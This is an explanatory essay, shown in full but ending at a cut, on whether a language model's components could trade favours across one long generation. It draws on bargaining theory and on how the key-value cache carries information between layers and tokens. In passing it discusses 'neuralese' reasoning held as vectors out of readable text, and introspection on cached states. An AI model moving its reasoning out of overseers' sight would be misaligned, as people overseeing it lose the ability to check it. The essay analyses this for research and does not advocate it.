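# Can one long generation give a language model's internal components a shared history?

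## What does it mean for parts of one model to have a history?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, it produces one token (a word or a fragment of a word), adds that token to the text, and runs again on the longer text to produce the next. Recent models often generate thousands of tokens of reasoning, called the chain of thought, before answering. A rollout is one continuous generation, from the prompt to the last token, and a step is the computation behind a single token.

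In game theory, the history of a repeated game is the record of what each player did in earlier rounds. A player's strategy may depend on that history, for example by cooperating only with those who cooperated last time. Economists care about this because two parties who keep their valuations of a deal private will often miss deals that would have benefited both, and repeated interaction can sometimes help them reach those deals. Some AI safety researchers describe a single AI system as a collection of smaller agents that bargain with one another. If that description fits a language model, it matters whether a rollout of ten thousand tokens is one encounter between the model's parts or a long series of them.

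### How a transformer writes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position in the text separately. A component is any identifiable part of the model, such as a head, a feed-forward block, or a circuit made of several of these. *Decode-Branch Transformers* (2026) notes that a transformer applies the same layer weights at every position. A head therefore has the same weights at token 9,000 as it had at token 3, and only its inputs differ.

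Within a step, components communicate through the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a channel that does no processing of its own. A head typically works with only 64 or 128 of the stream's dimensions, so two heads can write to separate parts of it and never interact. What a component writes stays available to later layers unless another component removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons remove information by reading it and writing its negative.

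Attention moves information between positions. At each position, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. Roughly, following *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026), the query describes the information to look for, the key describes the information available at that position, and the value is the content that position would contribute. The head compares the current query with the keys at every position so far, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values.

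Recomputing those keys and values for every new token would be wasteful, so the software keeps them in a key-value cache. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) describes the cache as "write-once per token and read-forever". For Llama-3-70B, it takes up 327,680 bytes per token, or about 42 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens. Some systems save memory by permanently evicting old entries. The software discards a step's other intermediate results, including the residual stream, when the step ends. A later step can therefore use the tokens written so far and the cached keys and values, with limits on which layers can read which entries.

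### One system, several agents

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues for treating one system as many. Imagine an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, pepperoni or mushroom, and refuses to swap it for the other. A utility function, which gives each outcome a score for the agent to maximise, cannot capture this. If pepperoni scored higher, the agent would give up mushroom to get it, and if the two scored the same, it would be willing to swap either way. The behaviour does fit a committee in which one member cares only about pepperoni, the other cares only about mushrooms, and any change needs both votes.

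Wentworth argued that such a committee can represent any non-circular preferences, including those of systems whose choices depend on the path they took. Financial markets are the main example. A market may respond differently to the same offer at the same prices if wealth has moved between traders in the meantime.

A committee of this kind is supposed to be efficient, meaning it doesn't waste resources. But when an outside offer would help one member a great deal and hurt another slightly, the committee accepts it only if the first can compensate the second. Wentworth therefore allows the traders in a market to "trade amongst themselves" until nobody objects. Without such trades, the member who would be hurt vetoes the offer.

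*Why Not Subagents?* (2023) relies even more on deals. In it, Wentworth and a co-author withdrew part of the earlier argument after a fellow researcher, Nate Soares, persuaded Wentworth that a committee of vetoes passes up gains. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. John's order of preference is pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, and David's is anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom. John therefore vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. So they sign a contract in advance in which John gives up the first veto and David the second. A lottery decides whether each promise binds, with the odds set so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. This suits both, since both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Subagents who keep finding such contracts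 end up behaving like a single utility maximiser, barring what the post calls "some kind of bargaining breakdown".

That is a large exception. John and David can both read a table of their utilities, which most bargainers don't have, and the argument also assumes that they expect the same offers.

Other researchers have brought the idea of subagents closer to real networks, but without giving the subagents a past. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the next token, and the whole model as a weighted combination of them. They prove that every subagent can gain from joining the combination when there are at least three possible outcomes, but not when there are only two. Their analysis covers a single fixed timestep, so the subagents have no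 earlier behavior to remember. Chakrabarti and Balachundar (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention is a Multi-Player Game*, treat attention heads as players, but a head's move is its learned weights and its payoff is a share of the common training loss, so all the moves are made before a rollout begins. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) concerns debates between different perspectives that a model simulates in its reasoning text. Those perspectives are not subagents in the sense used here, which is components or groups of components that someone describes as having goals of their own.

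### Why private information blocks good deals

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied about the simplest bargain there is. A seller owns an object and a buyer might want it. Each knows what the object is worth to them and treats the other's value as an independent draw from a known range. A mechanism is any set of rules that determines, from what the two of them say or do, whether the object changes hands and how much the buyer pays. Ideally it would produce a trade exactly when the buyer values the object more. It should also satisfy these conditions:

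- Incentive compatibility: neither trader gains by misreporting their value, provided the other is honest.
- Participation: each trader, knowing their own value, expects to do at least as well as by walking away.
- Budget balance: the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, with no outside subsidy.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism can do all of this if the two ranges overlap and every value within them is possible (strictly, has positive probability density). The result covers ordinary haggling as well as formal schemes with honest reports, because for any equilibrium of any bargaining game, one can build an honest-reporting mechanism with the same outcomes.

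Suppose a buyer's and a seller's values are both uniform between 0 and 1. The buyer's value is higher half the time, by 1/3 on average, so efficient trade would be worth 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 on average. One scheme that encourages honesty has them trade whenever the buyer reports the higher value, with the buyer paying the seller's reported value and the seller receiving the buyer's. Neither can gain by lying, because a trader's own report affects only whether the trade happens, not the price that trader faces. But the buyer pays less than the seller receives, and a subsidy has to cover the difference. That difference equals the gap between their values, which averages 1/6 over all cases, so the subsidy is as large as the entire gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other scheme can achieve the same result with a smaller subsidy.

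Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades won't happen. The best feasible rule produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Schottmüller (2023) calculates in *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* that this yields an average gain of 9/64, which is about 84% of the ideal. A well-known procedure achieves this result. Both sides name a price at once, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, a seller with value *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. So a seller at 0.4 asks for about 0.52, a buyer at 0.6 offers about 0.48, and they don't trade, even though a price of 0.5 would have left each of them 0.1 better off. Each shaded their price by the right amount, given that the other was doing the same.

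The theorem has limits, and some of them matter for parts of a network. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with equal chances, a fixed price of 2 achieves efficient trade. The theorem also assumes that the two values are independent. Schottmüller points out that when they are correlated, a mechanism can draw out the private information at no cost, and two heads that read the same residual stream may well have correlated information. In *Bargaining among partners*, Loertscher and Marx (2024) find that two parties with equal bargaining power can typically bargain efficiently if each owns a large enough share of the asset at the start.

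### A dispute over checking

Suppose a reasoning model has just reached an answer to a mathematics problem. It could stop, or it could spend another 500 tokens checking.

Researchers have found components that contribute to shorter or longer reasoning. *ThinkEdit* (2025) identifies a small set of attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, that push a model toward short reasoning. *Prune to Probe* (Qi, 2026) identifies parts of the late feed-forward blocks that contribute to the model continuing after it has stated an answer.

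It is also unclear which side should win. *The Halt Vector* (2026) found that reasoning past the best stopping point made a correct answer wrong on 21.0% of problems and a wrong answer correct on 5.1%, though a running model can only estimate where that point is. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) measured a smaller loss in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. When a small model already had a correct answer, continuing lowered its accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, and a few problems accounted for most of the loss. Across six models, the chains that were still reasoning kept or improved their answers.

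We can call the component that favours stopping the Brake and the one that favours continuing the Checker, and treat both as subagents for the sake of argument. Only the Brake has information about what 500 tokens would be worth later in the problem. Only the Checker has information about how likely the answer is to be wrong, and so about what a check would be worth. Suppose both values are on a scale from 0 to 1 and the model stops by default, so that the Brake is the seller of the tokens and the Checker is the buyer. If checking is worth 0.6 and the tokens are worth 0.4 later, the model should check, but under the split-the-difference procedure it would not.

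This is a stylised example. Nobody has shown that these components hold this kind of information, and Qi's results give some reason for doubt. When Qi suppressed the continuation components, the model's response was no better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones (a score of 0.502, where 0.5 is chance). But the information does exist somewhere in the network. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to judge whether intermediate answers were correct. The probe was accurate, and using it to decide when to stop cut the number of tokens by 24% without hurting performance, so the models had been failing to use information they already had.

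Another difficulty is that the Checker, unlike a buyer, has no money to pay the Brake. The obvious substitute is an exchange of favours, in which the Brake gives way now and the Checker gives way in the next dispute. But this benefits the Brake only if there is a next dispute and some trace of the debt survives until then.

### Four tests of a history

For the favour to survive as a debt, the rollout must supply a history in the game theorist's sense. That comes down to four tests:

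1. The rollout records past conduct.
2. A component that acts later can read the record.
3. That component can attribute the conduct to the component responsible.
4. Its own conduct depends on what the other component did.

Suppose the Brake gives way at token 3,000 and the dispute comes up again at token 9,000. The text shows that the model ran a check, and the cache holds entries from the steps around the decision, so some record of the decision probably exists. But it may not include the Brake's part. Another component may have erased the Brake's output from the residual stream before any head turned it into a key or a value, or the system may have evicted the relevant entries from the cache.

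The Checker also can't use a record unless an attention head moves it to where the Checker operates. Even a readable record may not show which component was responsible for the harm or help. The text at token 3,000 looks the same whether the Brake gave way or a third component overrode it, but the Brake has made a concession for the Checker to reciprocate only in the first case.

A model can easily pass the fourth test without its components responding to each other's conduct, because everything a transformer writes depends on the text before it. A model that has already checked its answer may be less inclined to check again simply because the answer now looks secure, which is a response to the state of the problem. To show dependence on conduct, one would have to hold the text and the problem fixed, change only what the Brake did, and see whether the Checker's push toward checking also changed.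 Wentworth's market shows that the first kind of dependence doesn't require the second. Its behaviour depends on the path it took because wealth has changed hands, but no trader needs to remember what any other trader did.

Two components could pass all four tests and still skip the check that was worth 0.6 against 0.4. Efficiency needs more than a history.

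## What must repetition supply before private information stops blocking efficient deals?

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem concerns a buyer and a seller who meet once. If they expect to meet again, with something new for sale in every round, each has a reason to accept a bad round, because a trader who refuses could lose the later deals. How much those deals must be worth depends on how the traders settle their accounts and on what happens to a trader who refuses.

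### Future deals as an entry fee

Skrzypacz and Toikka (2015), in *Mechanisms for Repeated Trade*, found the exact condition under which repeated trade can be efficient, voluntary and unsubsidised. In their model, the seller can supply one unit per round. In round *t*, the buyer values the unit at *v*ₜ and the seller's cost is *c*ₜ. Each trader sees only their own number. The two numbers are independent of each other, and both may change over time. The traders share a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, which is the weight they give a gain in the next round relative to the same gain now.

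In any round, efficient trade is worth *v*ₜ − *c*ₜ if that is positive and nothing otherwise, which we can write as (*v*ₜ − *c*ₜ)⁺. Over an endless series of rounds, the gains from efficient trade are

*Y* = (1 − δ) × [(*v*₀ − *c*₀)⁺ + δ(*v*₁ − *c*₁)⁺ + δ²(*v*₂ − *c*₂)⁺ + …]

The factor 1 − δ turns the discounted sum into an average per round. E[*Y*] is the average that an outsider would expect, knowing neither trader's private information. The traders know more. Let *B* stand for what the buyer knows at the start, which is *v*₀ and perhaps something about how the value will develop, and let *S* stand for what the seller knows. Skrzypacz and Toikka's Proposition 1 is that a satisfactory mechanism exists exactly when

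min E[*Y* | *B*] + min E[*Y* | *S*] ≥ E[*Y*]

Each minimum (strictly, an infimum) is what the most pessimistic possible buyer or seller would expect. So the two worst-case expectations must add up to at least the ordinary expectation.

The proof starts by using the subsidised scheme from the one-shot case in every round. Each trader's price is the other's report, so each receives the whole gain from every trade, and an outsider has to contribute E[*Y*] per round on average.

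To get the money back, the outsider charges each trader a fee for joining. The fee has to be the same for every buyer, since otherwise buyers would misreport to lower it. Every buyer also has to be willing to pay it, so it can't exceed what the most pessimistic buyer expects to gain. The seller's fee is limited in the same way. The left side of the inequality is the most the two fees can raise, and the right side is what they have to cover.

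This shows that the condition is sufficient. It is also necessary. Under fairly mild smoothness assumptions, any two honest schemes that produce the same trades give each trader the same expected payoffs, up to a constant, so no other honest scheme can extract more from those trades. If the fees fall short, the smallest subsidy needed equals the shortfall.

The one-shot theorem is a special case. When values and costs have the same range, a buyer with the lowest possible value and a seller with the highest possible cost both expect no gain from a single round, so the fees raise nothing. But if only one trader has private information at the start, the condition always holds, because the other trader's lowest expectation is E[*Y*].

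The condition guarantees either that the budget balances in every round or that traders are willing to stay in every round. Guaranteeing both requires a stronger condition and a series of rounds with no known end.

### Why the threshold is one half

Now suppose both traders draw new, independent numbers from the same range in every round, and the rounds go on forever. The most pessimistic buyer starts with the lowest possible value. This buyer won't trade this round, but has the same prospects as anyone else from the next round on, and so expects δE[*Y*]. The most pessimistic seller expects the same. The condition becomes 2δE[*Y*] ≥ E[*Y*], which holds exactly when δ is at least 1/2.

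With values and costs uniform between 0 and 1, E[*Y*] is 1/6, or about 0.167. At a discount factor of 0.6, each trader will pay a fee worth up to 0.1 per round, and the total of 0.2 exceeds the 0.167 needed. At a discount factor of 0.4, each will pay at most 0.067, for a total of 0.133. An outsider would have to make up the missing 0.033, which is a fifth of the gains from trade.

The more slowly values change, the harder the condition is to meet, and if they never change, repetition doesn't help. Even fresh draws may not be enough if the traders know too much about the distribution they come from. In Skrzypacz and Toikka's example, each trader privately knows whether their values tend to be high or low. With the widest range of tendencies the example allows, the most pessimistic buyer and seller each expect only half the ordinary gain in every later round. Traders won't pay more for future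 rounds than they expect to gain from them, so the fees raise only δ/6, which is less than the cost of 1/6 for every δ below 1.

### Three ways to balance the books

Athey and Miller (2007), in *Efficiency in repeated trade with hidden valuations*, had already derived the threshold of 1/2 in a different way. They studied only fresh draws and spread the fee over the rounds. In the uniform case, each trader pays 1/12 every round, on top of the payments that keep them honest. A trader with nothing to gain today loses 1/12 but expects a net gain of 1/12 in each later round. Those later gains are worth δ/(1 − δ) × 1/12 today, which covers the fee exactly when δ is at least 1/2. The trader pays because refusing would end all future trade between the two.

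Athey and Miller's scheme completes the deal that split-the-difference bargaining missed in the dispute over checking, where the buyer's value was 0.6 and the seller's 0.4. The buyer pays 0.4 plus the fee, about 0.483, and the seller receives 0.6 minus the fee, about 0.517. An outsider covers the gap of 0.033. In a round without a trade, both traders pay the fee and the outsider collects 0.167. The outsider's gains and losses cancel on average, but their running total is a random walk, so it eventually passes any fixed limit. Either the outsider or the traders therefore need unlimited funds.

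Because no real institution could offer that, Athey and Miller compared three budget rules:

- **The budget balances on average.** Efficient trade is possible whenever δ is at least 1/2.
- **The budget balances in every round.** Efficient trade is impossible, and more patience doesn't close the gap. In the uniform case, the best scheme is to post a price of 1/2 in each round and let both traders take it or leave it. This captures 75% of the possible gains at any discount factor.
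- **The traders share an account with a floor and a ceiling.** They can pay surpluses into it and draw on it for deficits. At a discount factor of 0.67 they can capture 90.1% of the gains, and at 0.95 they can capture 98.9%.

The 75% is lower than the 84% available to traders who meet only once because Athey and Miller set a higher standard of honesty. Telling the truth must be a trader's best policy even after finding out the other's value, whereas in the one-shot result, it only has to be best on average. They chose the higher standard because it is hard to think of an institution that reliably keeps traders from learning about each other.

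The shared account works by changing the rules of trade as the balance changes. When it is nearly empty, the traders pass up some worthwhile deals, which allows them to avoid any withdrawal. With somewhat more in the account, they trade efficiently and pay in on average. Higher still, they trade efficiently and draw out on average. Near the ceiling they skip a round of trade and pay themselves a lump sum. The more patient they are, the less time they spend at the two wasteful extremes, though they also need a bigger account:

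| Discount factor | Share of possible gains | Largest balance (object worth at most 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 90.1% | 2.65 |
| 0.80 | 93.0% | 3.21 |
| 0.90 | 96.7% | 4.65 |
| 0.95 | 98.9% | 7.52 |
| 0.99 | 99.998% | 30.51 |

Another version of the account makes trade exactly efficient at discount factors of 0.93 or higher, but at 0.95 it has to hold about four times as much. Both versions assume that the traders don't team up to drain the account.

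An account like this is a form of memory. Its balance is the sum of every past surplus and deficit, and the same pair of values can lead to a trade at one balance but not at another. Neither trader has to remember any past deal, and the balance doesn't show which of them ran it down. But something must carry the balance from one round to the next, and the rules in later rounds must depend on it. Athey and Miller prove that a scheme with the same rules at every balance can't be efficient and also keep the account within bounds, since a long enough run of similar rounds would empty or overfill it.

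When the budget has to balance in every round, the traders can still make their behaviour depend on the whole record of past reports. In Athey and Miller's numerical results, doing so gained them little or nothing over the posted price, and it helped much less than having an account in which to keep a surplus.

But that finding depends on the stricter standard of honesty. Under the ordinary standard, traders who are patient enough can be fully efficient with a budget that balances in every round.

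### Rationing what a player can claim

These schemes rely heavily on money, and the Checker had none. Jackson and Sonnenschein found a way to keep players honest by counting their reports (*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, 2005; journal version 2007).

In their bargaining example, a seller's value for an object is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and a buyer's is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. They are meant to trade whenever the buyer's value is higher, at a price halfway between the two values. This fails with a single object because a seller can gain by overstating their value. A seller who values the object at 0.1 and says so can expect a profit of 0.25. Claiming 0.5 instead loses some sales but raises the price on the rest, which increases the expected profit to 0.33.

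Suppose the two have *K* such objects to trade, each with its own independent values, and each player must report every possible value on exactly a fifth of them. A seller who claims 0.5 for an object worth 0.1 uses up one report of 0.5 and must misreport elsewhere to meet the quota. The simplest way is to report 0.1 for an object worth 0.5, swapping the two reports. With honest reports, the seller gains 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 on these two objects. With the swap, the seller gains 0.33 on the first but loses 0.15 on the second by selling it too cheaply, for a total of 0.18.

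The same reasoning applies far beyond this example. A swap doesn't change how often the seller makes each report, so it doesn't affect the buyer's prospects. If the swap made the seller better off, a different rule could have helped the seller without hurting the buyer, and the target rule wouldn't have been efficient.

Some misreports are unavoidable, because a player's actual values rarely match the quota. With 100 objects, the quota is 20 reports of each value, but a seller may find that 24 objects are worth 0.1 and only 17 are worth 0.9. On average, a player must misreport about 8 objects out of 100, but only about 80 out of 10,000. The share of objects misreported falls in proportion to 1/√*K*, and the loss of efficiency approaches zero with it.

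Jackson and Sonnenschein originally claimed that there is always an equilibrium in which players misreport as rarely as the quota allows. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) corrected this in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) “Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions”*. In their counterexample, a player faces three problems and must report each of three types, A, B and C, once. The player's true types are A, A and B, so reporting A, C, B would meet the quota with one misreport. But if reporting an A as a C would hurt the player badly, the player will prefer to report A, B, C, which takes two misreports but does less harm. The corrected upper limit on misreports is the smallest possible number multiplied by one less than the number of types, which is four times the minimum in the bargaining example. The share of misreports still goes to zero as *K* grows, so the main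 theorem stands.

A later paper, *A note on linked bargaining*, gives a more elaborate version of the scheme, in which the loss shrinks exponentially with *K*. Another later paper, *Inefficiencies on Linking Decisions*, finds that in voting problems, no finite number of linked decisions achieves full efficiency.

Even so, linking two decisions can be worthwhile, and it doesn't take money. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions (Extended Version)*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004) describe two people who vote on a yes-or-no question that each cares about either a little or a lot. If they disagree, they toss a coin, which gives the wrong result half the time when one of them cares more. They can't ask who cares more, because both would say "a lot". But if there are two questions, each person can mark exactly one as more important, which reduces the errors to a quarter of such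 cases.

Linking requires many independent problems. If the seller instead valued all *K* objects equally, the quota would force the seller to misreport the value of four-fifths of them. Whoever sets the quota must also know how often each value tends to come up. Finally, something must enforce the quota, since a player who could ignore it would claim an extreme value every time.

Linking doesn't require patience if the players settle all *K* problems together. It also doesn't require punishment, because a player who is as honest as the quota permits comes close to the target payoff whatever the other player does. If the problems arrive one after another, patience matters because discounting shrinks the later ones until they hardly count. Jackson and Sonnenschein's result for that case requires a discount factor close to 1.

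### The right to refuse

Linking also restricts refusal. In Jackson and Sonnenschein's version with voluntary participation, a player can reject the whole package but not individual deals. This matters because the original impossibility result depends on the participation constraint, which lets traders refuse. If they have to take part, private information doesn't prevent efficiency even in a single round.

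The mechanism that achieves this is due to d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1979). Garrett (2016), in *Ready to trade?*, describes it as efficient, incentive compatible and budget balanced, but not necessarily attractive enough for everyone to join. Its principle is to charge each trader for the average effect of their report on the other. For a buyer's value *b* and a seller's value *s*, both uniform between 0 and 1, one version works like this. The object changes hands whenever *b* is greater than *s*, and whether or not it does, the buyer pays the seller

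1/4 + (*b*² − *s*²)/2

If the payment is negative, the seller pays the buyer. A buyer with value *b* who reports *r* gets the object with probability *r* and pays *r*²/2 plus an amount that the report can't affect. The buyer's expected payoff is *br* − *r*²/2 plus a constant, which is highest when *r* equals *b*. A similar calculation shows that the seller should be honest too. The deal between a buyer who values the object at 0.6 and a seller who values it at 0.4 goes ahead at a price of 0.35, and no outsider has to contribute anything.

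Some traders lose by taking part and would opt out if they could. A buyer who values the object at 0 never gets it but pays 1/12 on average, and a seller who values it at 1 never sells it and also loses 1/12 on average.

Repetition can persuade these traders to take part. Suppose they use the same payments in every round, with fresh values each time. Each decides whether to take part before seeing the other's report, and anyone who refuses is permanently excluded. Each trader gains 1/12 per round on average, so by the same calculation as before, even a trader with the least favorable value stays in when δ is at least 1/2. The budget also balances in every round. This doesn't contradict Athey and Miller's negative result, because honesty here is best only on average over the other's possible values. A trader who knew the other's value might do better by lying.

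The threat of permanent exclusion is essential. In Garrett's model, each trader becomes ready to deal at a random date, which could be any date and which only that trader observes. The trader can join then or at any later time. A buyer with a low value today can therefore wait until tomorrow and join as if only just ready. Since the buyer can have tomorrow's deals without joining today, those deals are no reason to pay a fee today.

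Garrett proves that if the possible values and costs overlap at every date, efficient trade again runs an expected deficit, however patient the traders are and however quickly their values change. The smallest possible deficit is the same as if each round were a separate one-shot deal. In the uniform case with fresh draws, that deficit equals the entire gain from trade, just as in Myerson and Satterthwaite's original setting. Balancing the budget would require at least one date at which trade was certain to be worthwhile.

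Garrett's model has the same number of rounds as Skrzypacz and Toikka's, but the two differ in whether a trader who holds out today can be excluded from tomorrow's deals.

### A checklist

When both sides have private information and can refuse a deal, repetition must supply the following. Linking many problems at once can replace some of these requirements, as noted.

1. **Several rounds with payoffs.** The players must gain or lose something in each round, and must have more rounds ahead of them. Linking needs many separate problems, though not necessarily at different times.
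2. **Private information that changes.** A player whose prospects are poor now must have a real chance of better ones later. Linking likewise needs values that differ from problem to problem.
3. **Conduct that is readable and attributable.** Nobody can exclude a player for refusing, or hold a player to a quota, without knowing who did what. Either the other players must be able to tell, or whatever administers the scheme must.
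4. **A store for balances or counts.** Something must carry the account balance or the number of reports already used into later decisions, and those decisions must depend on it. A scheme that balances its budget in every round can do without the account, if the ordinary standard of honesty is enough.
5. **Enforcement or patience.** Either something holds the players to the rules, or they care enough about future rounds to comply willingly. Patience works only if a player who refuses today loses access to the later deals. With fresh draws in every round, it takes a discount factor of at least 1/2.

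## By what routes can earlier computation reach a component that acts later?

A component can reciprocate another's earlier help only if some trace of that help reaches it, through either the text or the key-value cache. The cache holds far more information than the text, but it carries that information only from earlier layers to later ones.

### What a layer of attention can read

Write *x*(*L*, *i*) for the residual stream as it enters layer *L* at position *i*. An attention head in layer *L*, working at the current position *t*, has three learned matrices, *Q*, *K* and *V*. They give a query for the current position, and a key and a value for every position *i* up to *t*:

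*q* = *Q* *x*(*L*, *t*),  *k*ᵢ = *K* *x*(*L*, *i*),  *v*ᵢ = *V* *x*(*L*, *i*)

The weight on each position and the head's output are then:

*w*ᵢ = exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ/√*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*)

output = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₜ*v*ₜ

Here *d* is the number of entries in a key, and the sum Σ runs over positions 1 to *t*. A fourth matrix maps the output back into the residual stream.

The head gets information from an earlier position *i* only through *x*(*L*, *i*). At that stage, the stream contains only the embedding of token *i* (the vector that represents it) and the outputs of layers 1 to *L* − 1 at that position. Layer *L* computes its keys and values before adding its own output, which first appears in *x*(*L* + 1, *i*). A head in layer *L* can therefore use what lower layers computed at earlier positions, but not what its own layer or higher layers computed there.

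Relaying the information in several hops doesn't get around this, because each attention head writes what it has read into the residual stream at its own position, and from there the information can only move to higher layers. Feed-forward blocks receive information from earlier positions only through attention.

Take a model with four layers and a text of three tokens. Suppose each layer writes something at token 1. The cache makes that work available as follows:

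| Layer that did the work at token 1 | Layers that can read it from the cache at tokens 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | none |

In a four-layer model, the cache can carry output from the writing layer to the reading layer in six of the 16 possible pairings. In a model of any depth, it carries output only from lower layers to higher ones, so a component can't use it to read its own earlier output or that of other components in the same layer. An attention head can read its own earlier keys and values, but those are computed from its input, not its output.

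Early layers can't directly use what higher layers computed at previous tokens, as Huang, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Latent Recurrent Transformer*, but they can receive some of that information through the generated text. After layer 4, the model converts the finished stream at token 1 into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one. That becomes token 2, and its embedding enters at layer 1, so every layer can read it.

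A two-way exchange between components in different layers therefore has to pass through tokens in one direction. In the dispute over checking, the Brake may sit in the middle layers and the Checker in the late ones, where *ThinkEdit* and Qi found components of each kind. The Checker at token 9,000 can then receive information through the cache about how the Brake yielded at token 3,000. If the Checker yields in turn, only the text can carry that information back to the Brake.

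A running balance, like the one in Athey and Miller's shared account, is harder to keep than a rough count, which one head can get by averaging over thousands of earlier positions at once. Each decision in the account depends on the balance, and therefore on the decisions before it. If this chain runs only through the cache, each decision has to be made at least one layer higher than the last, so an 80-layer model could fit at most 80 decisions, each made by a different component. For one component to keep making decisions based on its own past ones, some information about the balance has to appear in the text.

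### Seventeen bits against two million

A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most log₂(128,000), or about 17, bits, and usually much less. A token the model gave a 90% probability carries only about 0.15 bits.

The post *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* points out that the model loses information here twice, first when it reduces its residual stream to token probabilities and again when it samples a single token. Suppose a late component raises the probability of "Wait" from 20% to 40%. Even this large increase may change the sampled token only about one time in five. The rest of the time, the text is the same as if the component had done nothing.

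Llama-3-70B's cache stores 327,680 bytes per token, or about 2.6 million bits, which is more than 150,000 times the most a token can carry. The amount of useful information is smaller, since neighbouring layers store similar information. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* reports almost no loss of accuracy on two smaller models after shrinking their caches by a factor of about 5.8. The cache is also an incomplete copy of the residual stream. In Llama-3-70B, each layer stores 2,048 numbers per token, while the residual stream has 8,192.

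The cached vectors contain more than a record of which words appeared. *Beyond Speedup* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) used them to estimate whether a model's answers to mathematics problems were correct. With Qwen2-7B, a correct answer outscored an incorrect one 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a similar method that used the full residual stream. With Llama-3.1-8B the figure was 64%, compared with 73% for the full-stream method on a slightly older version of the model. The cached vectors were poor general-purpose summaries of a text, scoring between 0.35 and 0.63 on four classification tasks, while a model built for the purpose scored between 0.71 and 0.95.

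So the wide channel runs only upward, and the text, which can reach every layer, is a very narrow channel. It could still be enough for an exchange of favours, because recording which component gave way last time takes a single bit. But getting that bit into the text is difficult, because a component shares the choice of each token with every other component that affects it.

### Many paths, none of them downward

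In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could detect tampering with its cached states. Some of their prompts included a document that sets out an argument by the writer known as Janus. In this argument, the residual stream carries information up through the layers, the cache carries it across positions, and these moves can come in any order. Between one point in the network and another that is *n* layers higher and *m* positions later, there are C(*m* + *n*, *n*) possible paths, one for each way of choosing which of the *m* + *n* moves go up.

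Information that has to move up one layer and across two positions can take three paths. It can move up before, between, or after the two steps across. With ten layers and 100 positions, there are about 47 trillion paths.

The document uses this to reject the claim that language models can't, even in principle, introspect on their earlier internal states. The argument succeeds because a single path would make access possible, and the architecture has trillions.

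The number of paths is a poor guide to how much information gets through, because they all end in the same residual stream, which has a fixed number of entries. The count also doesn't show whether a trained model uses the paths, which is a question for experiments. DeLise and Cromelin (2026) make this distinction in *Thinking Outside the Box*, where they describe a similar calculation of their own as a statement about "possible causal dependence".

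Every path the argument counts still goes up to a higher layer or across to a later token. So no path through the cache leads from one component to another in a lower layer, however many tokens lie between them.

### Does a model see only its past text?

People often say that a language model starts afresh at every token, with only the text to go on. The post *an idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* argues that a step may compute a thousand times more information than one token can hold, but that the rest is effectively "deleted" for the next step. ("Neuralese" is reasoning that a model carries forward as vectors instead of words.) The post acknowledges that the cache stores a great deal, but argues that this makes no difference because a transformer without a cache would have almost exactly the same thoughts, only more slowly.

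That reply is partly right, because as long as the whole text remains, the software could throw the cache away and recompute every entry from the text and the weights. The only chance events in a rollout are the draws that pick the tokens, and their results are in the text. So an outsider with the text, the weights and enough computing power could work out what the Brake did at token 3,000.

Later steps can use more than the text. For example, the text at token 3,000 might be "so x = 4". An attention head at token 9,000 attends to vectors that lower layers computed at token 3,000, and those vectors may reflect how doubtful the answer was. This is true whether the software stores the vectors or recomputes them.

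The post itself quotes a more accurate account from *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In that account, later steps can access the model's intermediate activity at previous tokens, but information can pass from later layers to earlier ones only through tokens. The belief that a model has access only to its text is therefore true only of information passing from later layers to earlier ones.

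### What erases or thins the record

Cached and recomputed vectors are interchangeable only while the full text is available. In long rollouts, the full text is often unavailable because a complete cache takes up too much memory.

One remedy is a sliding window, which lets each position attend only to the most recent *W* positions. Information can still travel further, moving up to *W* − 1 positions at each layer. DeLise and Cromelin therefore put the maximum reach at the number of layers times *W* − 1. For a 32-layer model with a window of 512 tokens, this is 16,352 tokens.

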